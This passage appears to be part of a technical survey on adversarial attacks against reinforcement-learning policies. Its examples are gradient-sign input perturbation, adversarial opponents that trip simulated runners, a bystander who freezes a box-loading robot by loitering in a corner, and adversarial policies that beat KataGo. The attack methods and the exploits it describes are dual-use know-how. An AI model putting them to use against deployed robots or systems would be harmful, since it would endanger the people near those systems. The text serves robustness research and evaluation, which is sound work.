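With *altered inputs*, an attacker changes the numbers that pass from the sensors to the policy. Huang and colleagues were the first to show systematically that this works on deep reinforcement learning, according to *RoAd-RL* (2026), a paper on a library and benchmark for robust training. They degraded policies from three different learning algorithms with the *fast gradient sign method*:

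altered input = input + ε × sign(gradient)

The attacker uses the gradient to work out whether raising each number in the input would push the policy towards a worse choice or away from one. The attacker then changes every number by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction.

Tiny changes to many pixels can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a policy's preference for braking is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If noise changes every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the sum moves by about 0.01. If an attacker chooses the direction for each pixel, the sum moves by 1, a hundred times as much. A policy can therefore withstand random noise and still fail under a deliberate change of the same size.

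This attack requires access to the camera feed, which a pedestrian doesn't have. Gleave and colleagues point out that pedestrians and other drivers affect what a self-driving car's camera records, but only in physically possible ways. They can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

An *observed adversary* works within that limit. It affects the victim only through behaviour that the victim observes, and the victim's sensors measure that behaviour correctly.

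| | Picks behaviour to make the robot fail | Effect on sensor readings | Blocks or touches the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random disturbance | No | Through its own movement | Possibly |
| Altered inputs | Yes | Changes them directly | No |
| Observed adversary | Yes | Through its own movement | No |
| Blocking adversary | Yes | Through its own movement | Yes |

Researchers do not name these attacks consistently. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, also uses "adversarial policy" for methods that learn how to alter a victim's inputs, so two attacks with that label may need very different access to the victim. Most of the attacks on robot control that the survey lists were tested only in simulators.

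### Opponents that win by lying down

Gleave and colleagues demonstrated adversarial policies in simulated sports between two robots. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. *Kick and Defend* is a penalty shoot-out. In *Sumo Humans*, two humanoids on a round platform each try to stay standing longer than the other, and *Sumo Ants* is the same game with four-legged bodies. Each player senses the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints.

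The victims were strong policies that another group had released. They had trained by self-play against older versions of their opponents for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Carroll and colleagues' argument about competition suggests that such policies should cope with unexpected opponents, provided that self-play prepared them for the strongest one. Gleave and colleagues tested whether it had.

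The researchers froze the victim and trained an adversary against it with PPO. Because the victim is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary one-agent problem, as a robot does when it trains with a fixed human model. It doesn't need access to the victim's weights, because it learns by playing against the victim and receiving the result. The reward came at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training took 20 million steps, less than 3% of what the victims had needed, and about eight hours on four processor cores. Engineers of safety-critical systems commonly test a policy and then freeze it to avoid introducing new faults, which also gives an attacker a fixed target.

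In *You Shall Not Pass*, the adversary stopped the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker. The adversary dropped to the ground in a contorted position instead of standing up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversarial goalkeeper in *Kick and Defend* didn't stand up either.

In *Sumo Humans*, a wrestler that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the platform. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the adversary. Against two other victims, the adversaries won 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attack worked poorly in *Sumo Ants*.

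In most of these games, unfamiliar behaviour confused the victims only when an adversary had selected it. Gleave and colleagues tested the victims against one opponent that moved at random and another that lay limp. Both won less than 1% of games in *You Shall Not Pass* and the sumo games. In *Kick and Defend* they won 30% to 50%, which suggests that the kicker often misses even when the goalkeeper does nothing useful.

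### Hiding the adversary from the victim

An adversary on the ground might still win by physically getting in the way. Gleave and colleagues tested this with a *masked* victim. They fixed its reading of the opponent's position at a typical starting value and changed nothing else. The table gives the share of *You Shall Not Pass* games that the blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner does not see the blocker |
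|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

When the runner can't see its opponent, it does worse against an ordinary blocker, as expected, but against the adversary it goes from losing most games to winning 99% of them. The adversary's body is in the same places either way, so the runner's reaction to seeing it must cause most of the losses. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper because the only change is the removal of one input.

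The result also means that extra information can make a learned policy perform worse. An ideal reasoner can ignore whatever doesn't help, so extra information never lowers its average performance, but a trained network has no such guarantee. Masking isn't a general fix, though, because the masked runner lost 78% of its games to an opponent that actually tried to block it.

Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the activity inside the victim's network during games against an ordinary opponent, then used it to calculate how probable the activity was against other opponents. The adversary produced the least probable activity, but the random opponent's was only slightly more probable, and that opponent almost never won. Unusual activity alone therefore does not explain the failure, and a detector based on it would also flag harmless opponents.

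The researchers suspected that the attack depends on how many of the numbers in the victim's input the adversary controls. A humanoid's joint positions take up 24 of those numbers and an ant's only 15, which fits the attack's weak results in *Sumo Ants*. But the ant's four legs also make it harder to topple, which may account for some of the difference. If the researchers were right, a robot that receives only a person's location on a map should be fairly safe from this attack.

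### Five robots and two boxes

Lim and Soh tested this in a small simulated world called Blockland. Two boxes and a cart are on the robot's side of a road. At each step, the robot can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or interact with something nearby, which is how it picks up a box or puts it on the cart. It can carry one box at a time. The person has the same six actions but stays on the other side of the road, out of reach of the boxes, the cart and the robot.

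The robot receives twelve numbers. Ten are the horizontal and vertical positions of the robot, the person, the two boxes and the cart, and two are how many boxes the robot and the person are each holding. All twelve are exact, so the robot makes no perception errors. The person can affect only the two numbers that give their own position.

The robot earns 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for putting it on the cart, and loses 0.005 points per step. An episode ends when both boxes are on the cart or after 500 steps.

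Lim and Soh trained five robots with PPO for 800,000 steps each. All five used a network with two hidden layers of 64 units and differed only in the random numbers used in training. The human model picked one of its six actions at random at every step. Lim and Soh then froze the robots' policies and trained three adversaries against each robot, also with PPO for 800,000 steps. Each adversary's reward was the negative of the robot's reward.

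Each robot ran 30 times with the random person and 30 times with each of its own adversaries. With the random person, every robot's return was close to the maximum in every run. With its worst adversary, a robot's average return fell by up to 126%. The paper reports a significant fall for "all three robots" although it trained five, so it is unclear whether the other two had no significant fall or "three" is a mistake.

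In most failures, the robot stopped moving while the person loitered in a small area near the edge of the map. In the paper's typical example, the robot loads the first box and sets off for the second, then stops permanently while the person stays in a corner. This differs from the freezing robot problem in crowds, where a planner stops because it predicts that every route is unsafe. Here the route is clear and nobody can enter it.

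### How bad a fall of 126% is

A robot that runs out of time loses 500 × 0.005 = 2.5 points, so its return depends on how far it got before it froze.

| What the robot does | Points for boxes | Time penalty | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads both boxes in 86 steps | 6 | −0.43 | 5.57 |
| Freezes with the second box in hand | 4 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| Freezes after loading one box | 3 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Freezes with the first box in hand | 1 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
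| Freezes from the start | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Robots from a later experiment in the paper typically earned 5.57 with the random person. If the robot with the largest fall normally earned about the same, its 126% fall took its average down to about −1.45.

The average of −1.45 is worse than the typical example, in which the robot freezes after one box and earns 0.5, a fall of 91%. A run with at least one box loaded earns 0.5 or more, and no run can earn less than −2.5, so the robot must have failed before loading any boxes in at least about two thirds of its runs.

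The percentage is not very informative because it depends on the time penalty. Without the penalty, a robot that froze from the start would earn 0, and the largest possible fall would be 100%. The adversary lowered this robot's score by about 7 of the roughly 8 points it could lose, so its exploitability is close to the maximum for the task.

The 150 runs with the random person had not revealed the problem. A random walker rarely reaches the edge and stays there, so what would happen if it did barely affects the average result. An adversary looks for such places and stays in them.

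### Why an irrelevant position affects the robot

The robot could have learned to ignore the person. In the first layer of the network, each unit multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results. If all the weights on the person's two coordinates were zero, nothing the person did could change the robot's actions. Lim and Soh tracked the total size of these weights during training and found that it never fell to zero.

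Training gives a robot's neural network little reason to handle positions it never encounters, so a bystander can disable the robot by moving to one of them. Suppose a unit in the first layer includes the term 0.5x − 2.5, where x is the person's horizontal position. If x stays between 4 and 6 throughout training, the term stays between −0.5 and 0.5, and the rest of the network can adjust to it without losing any reward. If an adversary then walks to x = 12, the term becomes 3.5, seven times its previous maximum, and nothing in training determined how the robot should respond to that value.

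Lim and Soh point out that later layers could in principle cancel the first layer's effect, but this is harder to learn. They did not trace how a particular freeze arose inside the network, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

The robots may also stay frozen because the network has no memory and computes each action from the current twelve numbers alone. Once the robot has stopped, only the person can change those numbers. If the person hardly moves, the input stays almost the same and the robot keeps choosing actions in the same way. A robot that remembered it had made no progress for 50 steps might have tried something else, though Lim and Soh did not test one.

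Removing the person's position from the input would completely remove this vulnerability in these robots, but few real robots could work without that information because they share a floor with people and need to avoid them.

### Adversaries trained on a different robot

An attacker can rarely train an adversary for 800,000 steps against somebody else's robot. Lim and Soh therefore tested each robot against the twelve adversaries trained on the other four robots. One of these adversaries lowered a robot's average return by 6.05 points, which would take it from about 5.6 to about −0.5. The same adversary lowered another robot's return more than the adversaries trained on that robot did. The effects varied a good deal from robot to robot.

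An attacker who knew or guessed how the target was trained might therefore train a copy of it, find a behaviour that disables the copy, and use it on the original. But these five robots, though trained separately, had the same network design, learning algorithm, reward and human model, and probably the same gaps in their training. The experiment does not show that an adversary would also work against a robot with a different network or one that trained with different people.

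A person could easily copy this behaviour by walking to a corner and staying there, whereas few people could reproduce the contortions of Gleave and colleagues' blocker.

### Training with a person who walks further

If the robots failed because the random person covered too little ground, training with a person who moves around more should help. Lim and Soh replaced the random person with one who follows a *natural walk*, picking a random direction, keeping to it for 5 to 15 steps, then picking another.

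On open ground, a person who picks one of six actions at random, four of which are movements, typically ends up about √(500 × 4/6) ≈ 18 steps from the starting point after 500 steps, because most of the movements cancel out. With the natural walk, 500 steps make up about 50 straight stretches averaging 10 steps each, and the person typically ends up about 74 steps away, four times as far. Lim and Soh's maps of where the person went confirm that the natural walk covered much more of the available space.

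They then tested five robots trained with the natural walk against the random person and all 15 adversaries. Average returns ranged from 5.27 to 5.60, and nearly all were within a few hundredths of 5.57. The robots no longer froze regularly, though the lowest averages could still include an occasional freeze. If each average covers 30 runs, as in the earlier tests, one run in which the robot froze from the start would lower it from 5.57 to 5.30.

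The weights on the person's position had not fallen to zero in these robots either, so an engineer could not have told the robust robots from the fragile ones by checking whether the network had learned to ignore the person. Lim and Soh suggest that the robust robots had learned to respond correctly because they had met the person in so many places, but leave that idea to future work.

All 15 adversaries in this test had trained against the original robots. Lim and Soh report no new adversaries trained against the robots that had practised with the natural walk, so the test shows only that the old attacks stopped working. New attacks might still succeed, as they did for Gleave and colleagues. When they retrained the runner against its adversary, the adversary's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%. But new adversaries trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first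 had before the retraining.

The natural walk might hold up better because it wasn't fitted to any particular adversary and it exposes the robot to a wide range of values for the only two numbers the person controls. Gleave and colleagues' new adversaries won by lying where the runner would trip over them, and the road in Blockland prevents that. But a freeze may depend on where the robot and the boxes are as well as on the person, and the natural walk may not cover every combination.

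The exploitability of the retrained robots is unknown because no new adversaries were trained against them. Training another 15 would have taken as much work as training the first 15, and would have removed most of the uncertainty. Tests with the old adversaries establish only that the retrained robots' exploitability is at least 0.3, measured from their returns with the random person, compared with about 7 for the worst of the original robots.

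### What the box-loading result leaves open

Lim and Soh studied one small task with one learning algorithm, and they ask whether the weakness is common to neural networks or specific to PPO. They mention preliminary signs of the same attack in other standard simulated tasks, but their project page lists no later experiments, and there appears to be no published replication. The study involved no physical robot or real person. The random human model was also unusually poor. Most of the crowd and assistance policies described earlier trained with people who at least had somewhere to go or a task to do.

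Lim and Soh also did not test what happens when a person simply stands still at various points on the map, a control comparable to the limp opponent that Gleave and colleagues used. It is therefore unclear whether the adversaries had to find a rare pattern of movement or whether anyone who stopped near the edge would have frozen the robot. The second possibility would be worse for a working robot, because people could freeze it by accident.

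The experiment shows that accurate sensors and a simple input are not enough to protect a robot from a bystander. The robots received the exact position of everything around them, the person controlled only two of the twelve input numbers, and the best action never depended on either. A designer who had tested the robots only with the human model from training would have judged all five ready for use.

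### Bystanders in traffic and robots led into traps

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) later tested the idea in the strategy game StarCraft II and a simple driving simulator. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained "neutral" agents, which take no side in the victims' task, to make the victims fail.

Lim and Soh's adversaries learned from the robot's own reward, which an outsider would not normally know. Peng and colleagues reward the adversaries for signs of failure that anybody could observe, namely damage to the victims and delay in their task. The adversaries see only their own surroundings, so a second network estimates how much each step contributed. Its training adjusts the estimates until their sum over an episode matches the outcome, by minimising

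(outcome − sum of the step estimates)²

An attacker therefore only needs to find out at the end of each episode how well the victims did. The table gives the victims' success rates in four of the six scenarios.

| Scenario | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Motorway, three victim cars | 100% | 12% |
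| Road junction, one victim car | 72% | 28% |

These losses are severe, but the sight of the neutral agents alone may not have caused them. Each driving scenario included three adversarial cars, which could have braked in front of the victim or occupied the gap it needed. Some of the lost trips may have been impossible for any driver to complete. The driving results show that bystanders can make the victim fail at its task, but they are weaker evidence of a fault in its policy than Lim and Soh's frozen robots.

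An attack on navigation can also succeed when the robot's policy works as intended and keeps it clear of whatever approaches. *Intelligent Physical Attack Against Mobile Robots With Obstacle-Avoidance* (2019) describes an attacking robot that watches how a mobile robot avoids obstacles, learns the pattern, and uses it to steer its victim into a trap. The method isn't specific to deep reinforcement learning. It assumes that the attacker is faster than the victim and observes it without error, and that the victim moves in a regular way. Any robot that gives way to people lets them influence where it goes, and a person can use this to drive it into a corner.

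This makes exploitability hard to interpret for robots that move through crowds. When an adversarial pedestrian stops such a robot, the cause may be sensible caution, a blocked route or a faulty reaction to an unfamiliar sight. The masking test would not separate these causes, because a robot that can't see the pedestrian may run into them. A version of Lim and Soh's road could separate them if the adversary walked behind a glass wall and the robot was told that nobody could come through it. A robot that still stopped would be reacting to something that could not affect its trip.

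## Would ordinary people cause such failures?

An adversary trained in simulation need not move like a person, as the contortions of Gleave and colleagues' blocker showed. A designer might object that adversarial tests find failures nobody will cause. This objection applies less to Lim and Soh's adversaries, since anyone can loiter in a corner as they did, than to tests of robots that touch people, where the adversary controls a whole simulated body and can move it in ways no patient would.

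He and colleagues accept part of the objection. They argue that a robot may fail when a hostile program slightly alters a person's movement, yet cope with much larger changes that people make naturally. Reporting only the worst case would underrate such a robot, while testing only the movements from training would miss failures just beyond them. They therefore measure how badly a robot can fail at each level of human-likeness in the person's motion. They call the resulting curve the *natural-adversarial frontier* and their method for finding it RIGID.

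### How RIGID finds the frontier

RIGID starts with a fixed robot policy and recordings of the human model it trained with. It then trains an adversary, a new policy for the person's body, to minimise

robot's return + λ × penalty for unusual motion

The penalty comes from a second network, the *discriminator*, which is trained to distinguish the adversary's motion from the human model's. PPO updates the adversary, then the discriminator trains on the adversary's latest motion, and the two steps repeat. The penalty grows as the adversary's motion becomes easier to distinguish, so training favours movements that lower the robot's return but still resemble the human model's.

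When the weight λ is 0, the adversary is trained only to make the robot fail, and when λ is very large, it copies the human model. Each value of λ produces one adversary, which RIGID scores in two ways. *Naturalness* is the share of the adversary's motion that the discriminator wrongly classifies as the human model's. The *failure score*, which the paper calls adversarialness, is the robot's return, reversed and rescaled so that 0 is a good result for the robot and 1 is a bad failure.

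Suppose a robot is scratching someone's forearm, and the person could behave in three ways. The numbers are made up.

| Person's behaviour | Robot's return | Penalty | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 5 | Total, λ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the arm out, as in training | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lowers the arm halfway through | 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 14 |
| Flails | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 40 |

The adversary chooses the behaviour with the lowest total. It flails at λ = 1, lowers its arm at λ = 5 and behaves normally at λ = 40. It switches abruptly from flailing to lowering its arm at about λ = 2.9. He et al. saw similar jumps in practice, so RIGID finds the largest gap in naturalness and tries more values of λ inside it.

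To draw the frontier, suppose that flailing has a naturalness of 0, lowering the arm 0.6 and holding it out 1. The returns of 0, 2 and 10 become failure scores of 1, 0.8 and 0. If straight lines join the three points, the area under them is

0.6 × (1 + 0.8)/2 + 0.4 × (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70

A sturdier robot might still earn 6 when the person lowers their arm. Its failure score there is 0.4, and its area is 0.50. Both robots earn nothing when the person flails, so both have an exploitability of 10. The area distinguishes them because it also includes the behaviour in between, and a smaller area is better.

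The area gives every level of naturalness equal weight, although people presumably behave naturally most of the time, so a robot could improve its score by coping better only with flailing. He and colleagues recommend looking at the whole curve as well, since a robot with a small area can still be unsafe with a few unusual people.

### Failures close to normal behaviour

He and colleagues applied RIGID to the itch-scratching task from *Assistive Gym*. The itch is in the middle of either the forearm or the upper arm, and only the person knows which. A trial lasts 100 steps, about 15 seconds, and the robot succeeds if it makes useful contact with the itch for 25 of them. The researchers first trained a simulated person and a robot together. They then froze the simulated person's policy and used PPO to train a new robot to work with it. The new robot succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The researchers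 used forty recorded trials, ten minutes in all, as the standard of natural motion.

For each robot, RIGID trained 54 adversaries, which took 648 processor-core hours. Many adversaries with a naturalness between 0.4 and 0.8 made the robot fail. In some failures the robot hit the person on the head. Motion that the discriminator often could not distinguish from the training partner's could therefore cause failures in a robot that almost never failed with that partner. This partly answers the objection, since the person did not have to contort their body to cause these failures.

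At a naturalness of 0.6, the discriminator still classified 40% of the adversary's motion as foreign. The paper does not separate this motion from the rest, so some failures may depend on a few odd moments in an otherwise normal trial. Ordinary people might still cause such failures, for example by coughing or having a muscle spasm.

### Novices, an expert and fifteen judges

The frontier is informative only if the search finds the worst behaviour at each level of naturalness and if the discriminator matches people's judgement of what looks natural. He et al. checked both conditions with volunteers.

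Eight novices used virtual reality to control the simulated person's body. They watched a few successful trials and then did the task in their own way with each of two robots. One of the paper's authors also tried to make the robots collide with the simulated body. For both robots, RIGID had found behaviour that matched or beat every human attempt on naturalness and failure score together. This is fair evidence that the search does better than a person who improvises, although nine people could try only some of the possible behaviours.

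The author found one robot easier to break than the other. Extending an arm was enough to send it into an unstable rotation. That robot also had the larger area, which suggests that the score gives some indication of how a robot will do with people, but the comparison is based on two robots and one person's impression. The anecdote may be better evidence against the original objection than the curve is, because anyone might extend an arm.

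The paper mentions failures during ordinary use but gives no failure rate for the eight novices. It therefore shows that plausible movements can make the robot fail, but not how often a patient would happen to make one.

Fifteen other people then judged naturalness. They watched the simulated person from training, then saw side-by-side snapshots of a RIGID adversary and a novice with similar naturalness scores, and chose the one closer to the original. They found no large difference between the two. In two studies with five people each, trials with higher failure scores looked more dangerous to participants, and trials with higher naturalness scores looked more like the original.

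A snapshot shows a person's pose but not how they got into it. The discriminator has the same limitation because it has no memory and evaluates each moment separately. Both the judges and the discriminator could therefore rate rapid jerking between two ordinary poses as natural. He and colleagues acknowledge that the failures they found depend mainly on the body's position, and that a measure with memory might reveal subtler failures of timing.

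They also repeated the search with a different measure of naturalness, a statistical distance between two sets of recordings, which needs no discriminator. This search did worse in some cases but found failures the original had missed. The true frontier must therefore lie above the published one in places, so the area, like measured exploitability, is only a lower bound.

### Comparing four ways to train the robot

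He and colleagues used the area to compare four training methods. *Ordinary training* uses one simulated person. *Population training* uses several, here three. PALM also trains with varied people, and adds a network that summarises how the current person is behaving. The fourth method starts with the robot from ordinary training. The researchers picked the adversaries with a naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8 that had hurt its performance most, then resumed its training with these adversaries as its partner 15% of the time.

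| Training method | Area under the frontier (lower is better) | Success with the normal simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.630 | 100% |
| Population training | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM | 0.668 | 95% |
| Retraining on found failures | 0.473 | 100% |

Although the paper says both existing robust methods have a better area than ordinary training, PALM's area is worse in its figures. Population training reduced the area by 0.046 but failed one cooperative patient in six, a trade-off few clinics would accept.

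Neither difference is large enough to trust. The paper gives a single area for each method, with no measure of spread, and He and colleagues warn that the curve is partly random. Two robots given ordinary training that differed only in its random numbers had visibly different frontiers. PALM's robot had also practised with itches anywhere on both arms, a broader task than the test, so the comparison may be unfair to PALM.

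Retraining on the failures that RIGID found reduced the area by a quarter without reducing success with the normal partner. But RIGID was also used to test the retrained robot. Drawing the new frontier meant training new adversaries against that robot, so the test was less circular than reusing the old ones. The new adversaries still came from the same search, under the same definition of natural, so the robot may have become robust mainly to the kind of failure that RIGID is good at finding. A frontier drawn with the other measure of naturalness, or a test with the expert in virtual reality, would have been more independent, but the paper reports neither for the retrained robot. The robot's area of 0.473 also means that many failures remain.

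### Natural compared with a simulated person

In all of these results, motion counts as natural if it resembles that of one simulated person, whose habits come from practising with a robot in a simulator. A real patient might lean forward to see what the arm is doing, or pull back to answer the phone. These ordinary movements do not appear in the ten minutes of recordings and could receive a low score. The unnatural end of the frontier, which a designer might be tempted to ignore, may therefore include things that patients do every day.

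The features that define naturalness also include the robot's pose and speed, and the contact forces. If the robot swings wildly, the whole trial will look unlike the recordings even if the person has done nothing unusual. This is another reason why some failures may belong closer to the natural end of the published curves.

Recordings of real people would fix the first problem, and He and colleagues propose using them. Ten minutes of recorded motion was enough for one simulated person. A standard that covered patients with different bodies and impairments would need far more, and it would still leave out anything those patients did not do during recording.

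### Table-tennis players looking for a weakness

Evidence from sport does not depend on how "natural" is defined. The opponent is a real person with a strong incentive to make the robot fail, and the score shows whether they succeeded.

*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan et al., 2024) describes a Google DeepMind robot arm that played 29 people who had never faced it. It won all its matches against beginners, 55% of those against intermediate players and none against advanced players. A controller chose one of 17 learned skills for each incoming ball. The skills were trained in simulation to return balls recorded from human play. Only about 9% of the recorded rally shots and 5% of the serves had underspin, the backward rotation that a chopping stroke gives.

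Skilled players found this gap. After the first game, most said they had followed no particular strategy or had only been testing what the robot could do. After the second and third, some said they had used underspin, and these players were significantly more likely to have won the match. They were also better players, so the correlation alone does not show that underspin caused their wins. However, the robot did return underspin less reliably. It returned 60% of balls with a topspin of about 80 radians per second, but only 50% of those with moderate underspin, and its return rate soon fell to zero as underspin increased.

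The players also changed the mix of balls by choosing shots that worked against the robot. With one fast backhand skill, the robot landed 70% of its returns in simulation and 41% in the matches. D'Ambrosio and colleagues attribute such drops partly to the reality gap and partly to opponents who sent harder balls, with more underspin, to win. Performance measured on a fixed set of recordings can therefore overestimate how well a robot will do against people who learn from its mistakes.

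The skilled players needed only a game or two of practice, far less than a trained adversary gets. Beginners, however, rarely identified a gap, and some intermediate players found one but could not hit the shots to exploit it. The robot also adapted, as its controller updated its preferences among the skills after every shot. Its win rate against intermediate players dropped in the second game and recovered in the third. The controller can replace a failing skill only with one the robot has already learned.

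The DeepMind robot is a borderline case of deep reinforcement learning. Its skills are neural networks that learned by trial and error, but their training used an *evolutionary strategy*. This method tests random changes to a network's weights and adjusts the weights in the directions that score better. D'Ambrosio and colleagues preferred it because PPO and soft actor-critic produced jerkier movements. The weakness to underspin came at least partly from the training data and the simulator, so a robot trained with a different algorithm would probably have had it too.

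Sony's table-tennis robot, Ace, used deep reinforcement learning for its rallies and a separate search program for its serves. Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues (2026), in *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*, trained it in simulation with soft actor-critic, one shot at a time. In April 2025 it beat three of five elite players and lost to both professionals it faced. People won most of their points with topspin shots hit harder than their average. Ace's return rate dropped noticeably for balls above 16 metres per second, but so did the human players' rate. This looks more like a limit on speed than a gap in what the robot had learned. Ace also returned balls that had clipped the net, which are rare and hard to simulate.

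The rally policy's inputs may help to explain this. It receives the ball's recent positions and spin and the positions of the robot's own joints, but nothing about the opponent's body. An opponent therefore cannot disrupt it with a strange posture, as the blocker did to Gleave and colleagues' runner, and can affect it only through the ball, whose flight follows known physics. A care robot, however, needs information about the patient's body.

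Ace also trained without a simulated opponent. Dürr and colleagues call human behaviour a key difficulty for training in simulation. Without a model of the opponent, they could not reward the robot for winning, so they rewarded it for returning each ball in a specified way.

Ace has since improved. According to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), it beat seven of eight professionals at least once between February and April 2026, after retraining on shots from earlier matches and receiving hardware upgrades. Some of these matches were internal assessments without outside umpires. Miu Hirano, one of the seven and once ranked fifth in the world, said that human opponents' emotions make their weaknesses easy to spot. Ace gave her no such clues, though she expected that men with a better serve or more power could break through its defence.

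None of the eight professionals had played Ace before. The results therefore show that its weaknesses are hard to find when players first face it, but not what an opponent could find over months of practice. Shiomi, the only player listed on two dates, won a quarter of the matches on the first date and none on the second, three weeks later. That is too little evidence to judge the effect of practice, especially as Ace was still changing.

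### Children who block a robot's path

Unlike table-tennis players who are invited to try to beat a robot, some members of the public work against robots unasked. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić and colleagues, 2015) and a companion study, *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?*, describe a social robot in the hallway of a Japanese shopping centre. Children insulted it, repeatedly stood in its way, and sometimes kicked and punched it.

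That robot did not use deep reinforcement learning, and the work predates the learned crowd navigation of CADRL and SARL, so it provides no evidence about faults in a trained policy. The incidents do show that people deliberately obstruct robots in ordinary public places, even when they know nothing about the software and have nothing to gain. The same behaviour defeated Liu and colleagues' TurtleBot.

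Children can also learn from the robot's reactions. A child who steps in front of it immediately sees whether it stops, and can then repeat the action or try something else.

Nobody appears, however, to have recorded a member of the public freezing from a distance a robot trained with deep reinforcement learning, as Lim and Soh's adversaries did. An operator might not recognise it if it happened, because a robot that stopped while someone loitered in a far corner would look as if it had broken down.

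## Does training with varied or hostile partners help?

The box-loading robots stopped freezing after they practised with a person who walked further, and the scratching robot failed less often after practising with simulated people who had made it fail. In both cases the researchers changed the training partner and kept the same learning algorithm. Some other groups train a policy against opponents designed to make it fail, while others train it with a wide range of cooperative partners. Varied cooperative partners have helped agents work with real people in a video game. Hostile partners can make a policy harder to defeat, but new adversaries have usually found another way to defeat it.

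### Training against an opponent that pushes

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) treated a simulator's errors as forces missing from training. For example, if real ground has more friction than simulated ground, an extra force acts on the robot's foot. They trained a second network, the adversary, to push the robot where a push would do the most harm, so that the robot would learn to cope.

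Training alternates between the two networks. The program first freezes the adversary and trains the robot to raise its return. It then freezes the robot and trains the adversary, whose reward is the robot's reward with the sign reversed. The two phases repeat until the policies settle. In the notation used for exploitability, training looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over h of J(π, h)

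where h ranges over the adversary's ways of pushing.

The designer decides where the adversary may push and how hard. With unlimited force, the adversary could make any robot fail, and the robot would learn nothing. In one task, where a cart has to balance a pole, the adversary pushes the pole further over when it leans. When the cart is moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel, so the cart has to speed up even more.

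Pinto and colleagues tested the method on the pole and on four simulated robots that run, walk, hop or swim. In tests without pushes, the best running and walking robots trained with an adversary scored 7% and 8% higher than the best ones with ordinary training. The other three tasks showed almost no difference. Robots trained with an adversary also coped better with changes in mass and friction, and with new adversaries trained against the frozen policies. They note that the new adversaries resembled those from training.

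This kind of practice might help a robot arm when a patient leans on it. It would not have helped the box-loading robots, because the person never touched them.

*Taming the Adversary* (2026) reports that the adversary can also learn faster than the robot, and its pushes then become so aggressive that they destabilize training. Its method scores the adversary by the harm it causes divided by the square of its force. A 2-newton push that loses the robot 8 points scores 8/4 = 2, while a 10-newton push that loses it 50 points scores only 0.5. The adversary therefore looks for small pushes that do a lot of harm.

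### How to test a defended policy

A robot that withstands the adversary it trained against may have learned to handle only that adversary's behavior. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, a simulated runner learned to beat one adversary but then lost to new ones. The proper test is to freeze the defended policy, train a new adversary against it, and measure the policy's return. Training several adversaries from different random starting weights searches for weaknesses more thoroughly than training one.

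The result means little without the adversary's training budget, because a short search can make any robot look safe. For a budget of B steps, the measured loss is

loss(B) = J(π, h₀) − lowest J(π, h) found within B steps

This loss can only grow as B grows. Testers should also report J(π, h₀), the return with the ordinary partner.

### Training against many opponents

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, suspected that defended policies keep failing because they were trained against too few opponents. They trained a policy against a population of n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. They froze the main policy and trained every opponent against it, then froze the opponents and trained the main policy against all of them, and repeated the cycle. Each agent trains for the same number of steps, so the total is n +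 1 times the main policy's own training steps.

In one test game, *Laser Tag*, two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a light beam. The victims trained for 25 million steps and the new adversaries for up to 50 million. An adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating a victim trained by self-play, and almost twice as many against one trained with 80 opponents.

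That protection took 81 times as much training for the defender, or 81 × 25 = 2,025 million steps with 80 opponents. The attacker needed almost twice as much training as before, and a successful attack took about 1.5% of the defender's total. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained victims on average. Those attacking self-play victims got worse after about 20 million steps, probably because their training had become unstable. A tester who looked only at the final scores could have concluded that self-play was the better defence.

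The other game, *Simple Push*, gave a more encouraging result. One player tries to get close to a target and keep its opponent away, but only the opponent knows which of two landmarks is the target. The standard attack failed until Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which each player could send one of 50 symbols. The symbols had no effect on the game, so an ideal policy would ignore them, just as the box-loading robots should have ignored the person's position. With the channel, adversaries got almost twice the return of an ordinary opponent against a self-play victim.

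Training with two opponents removed most of this weakness, and using up to 16 gave no further benefit. An adversary then had to train for at least as many steps as the victim to do better than an ordinary opponent. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents required depends on how many broad strategies the game allows. If so, a robot that works in contact with a patient's body may need many more training opponents than one that senses only a person's position.

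### Attack and defence in Go

The most thorough tests come from the board game Go, in which players place stones to surround territory. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program when the attacks began, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's.

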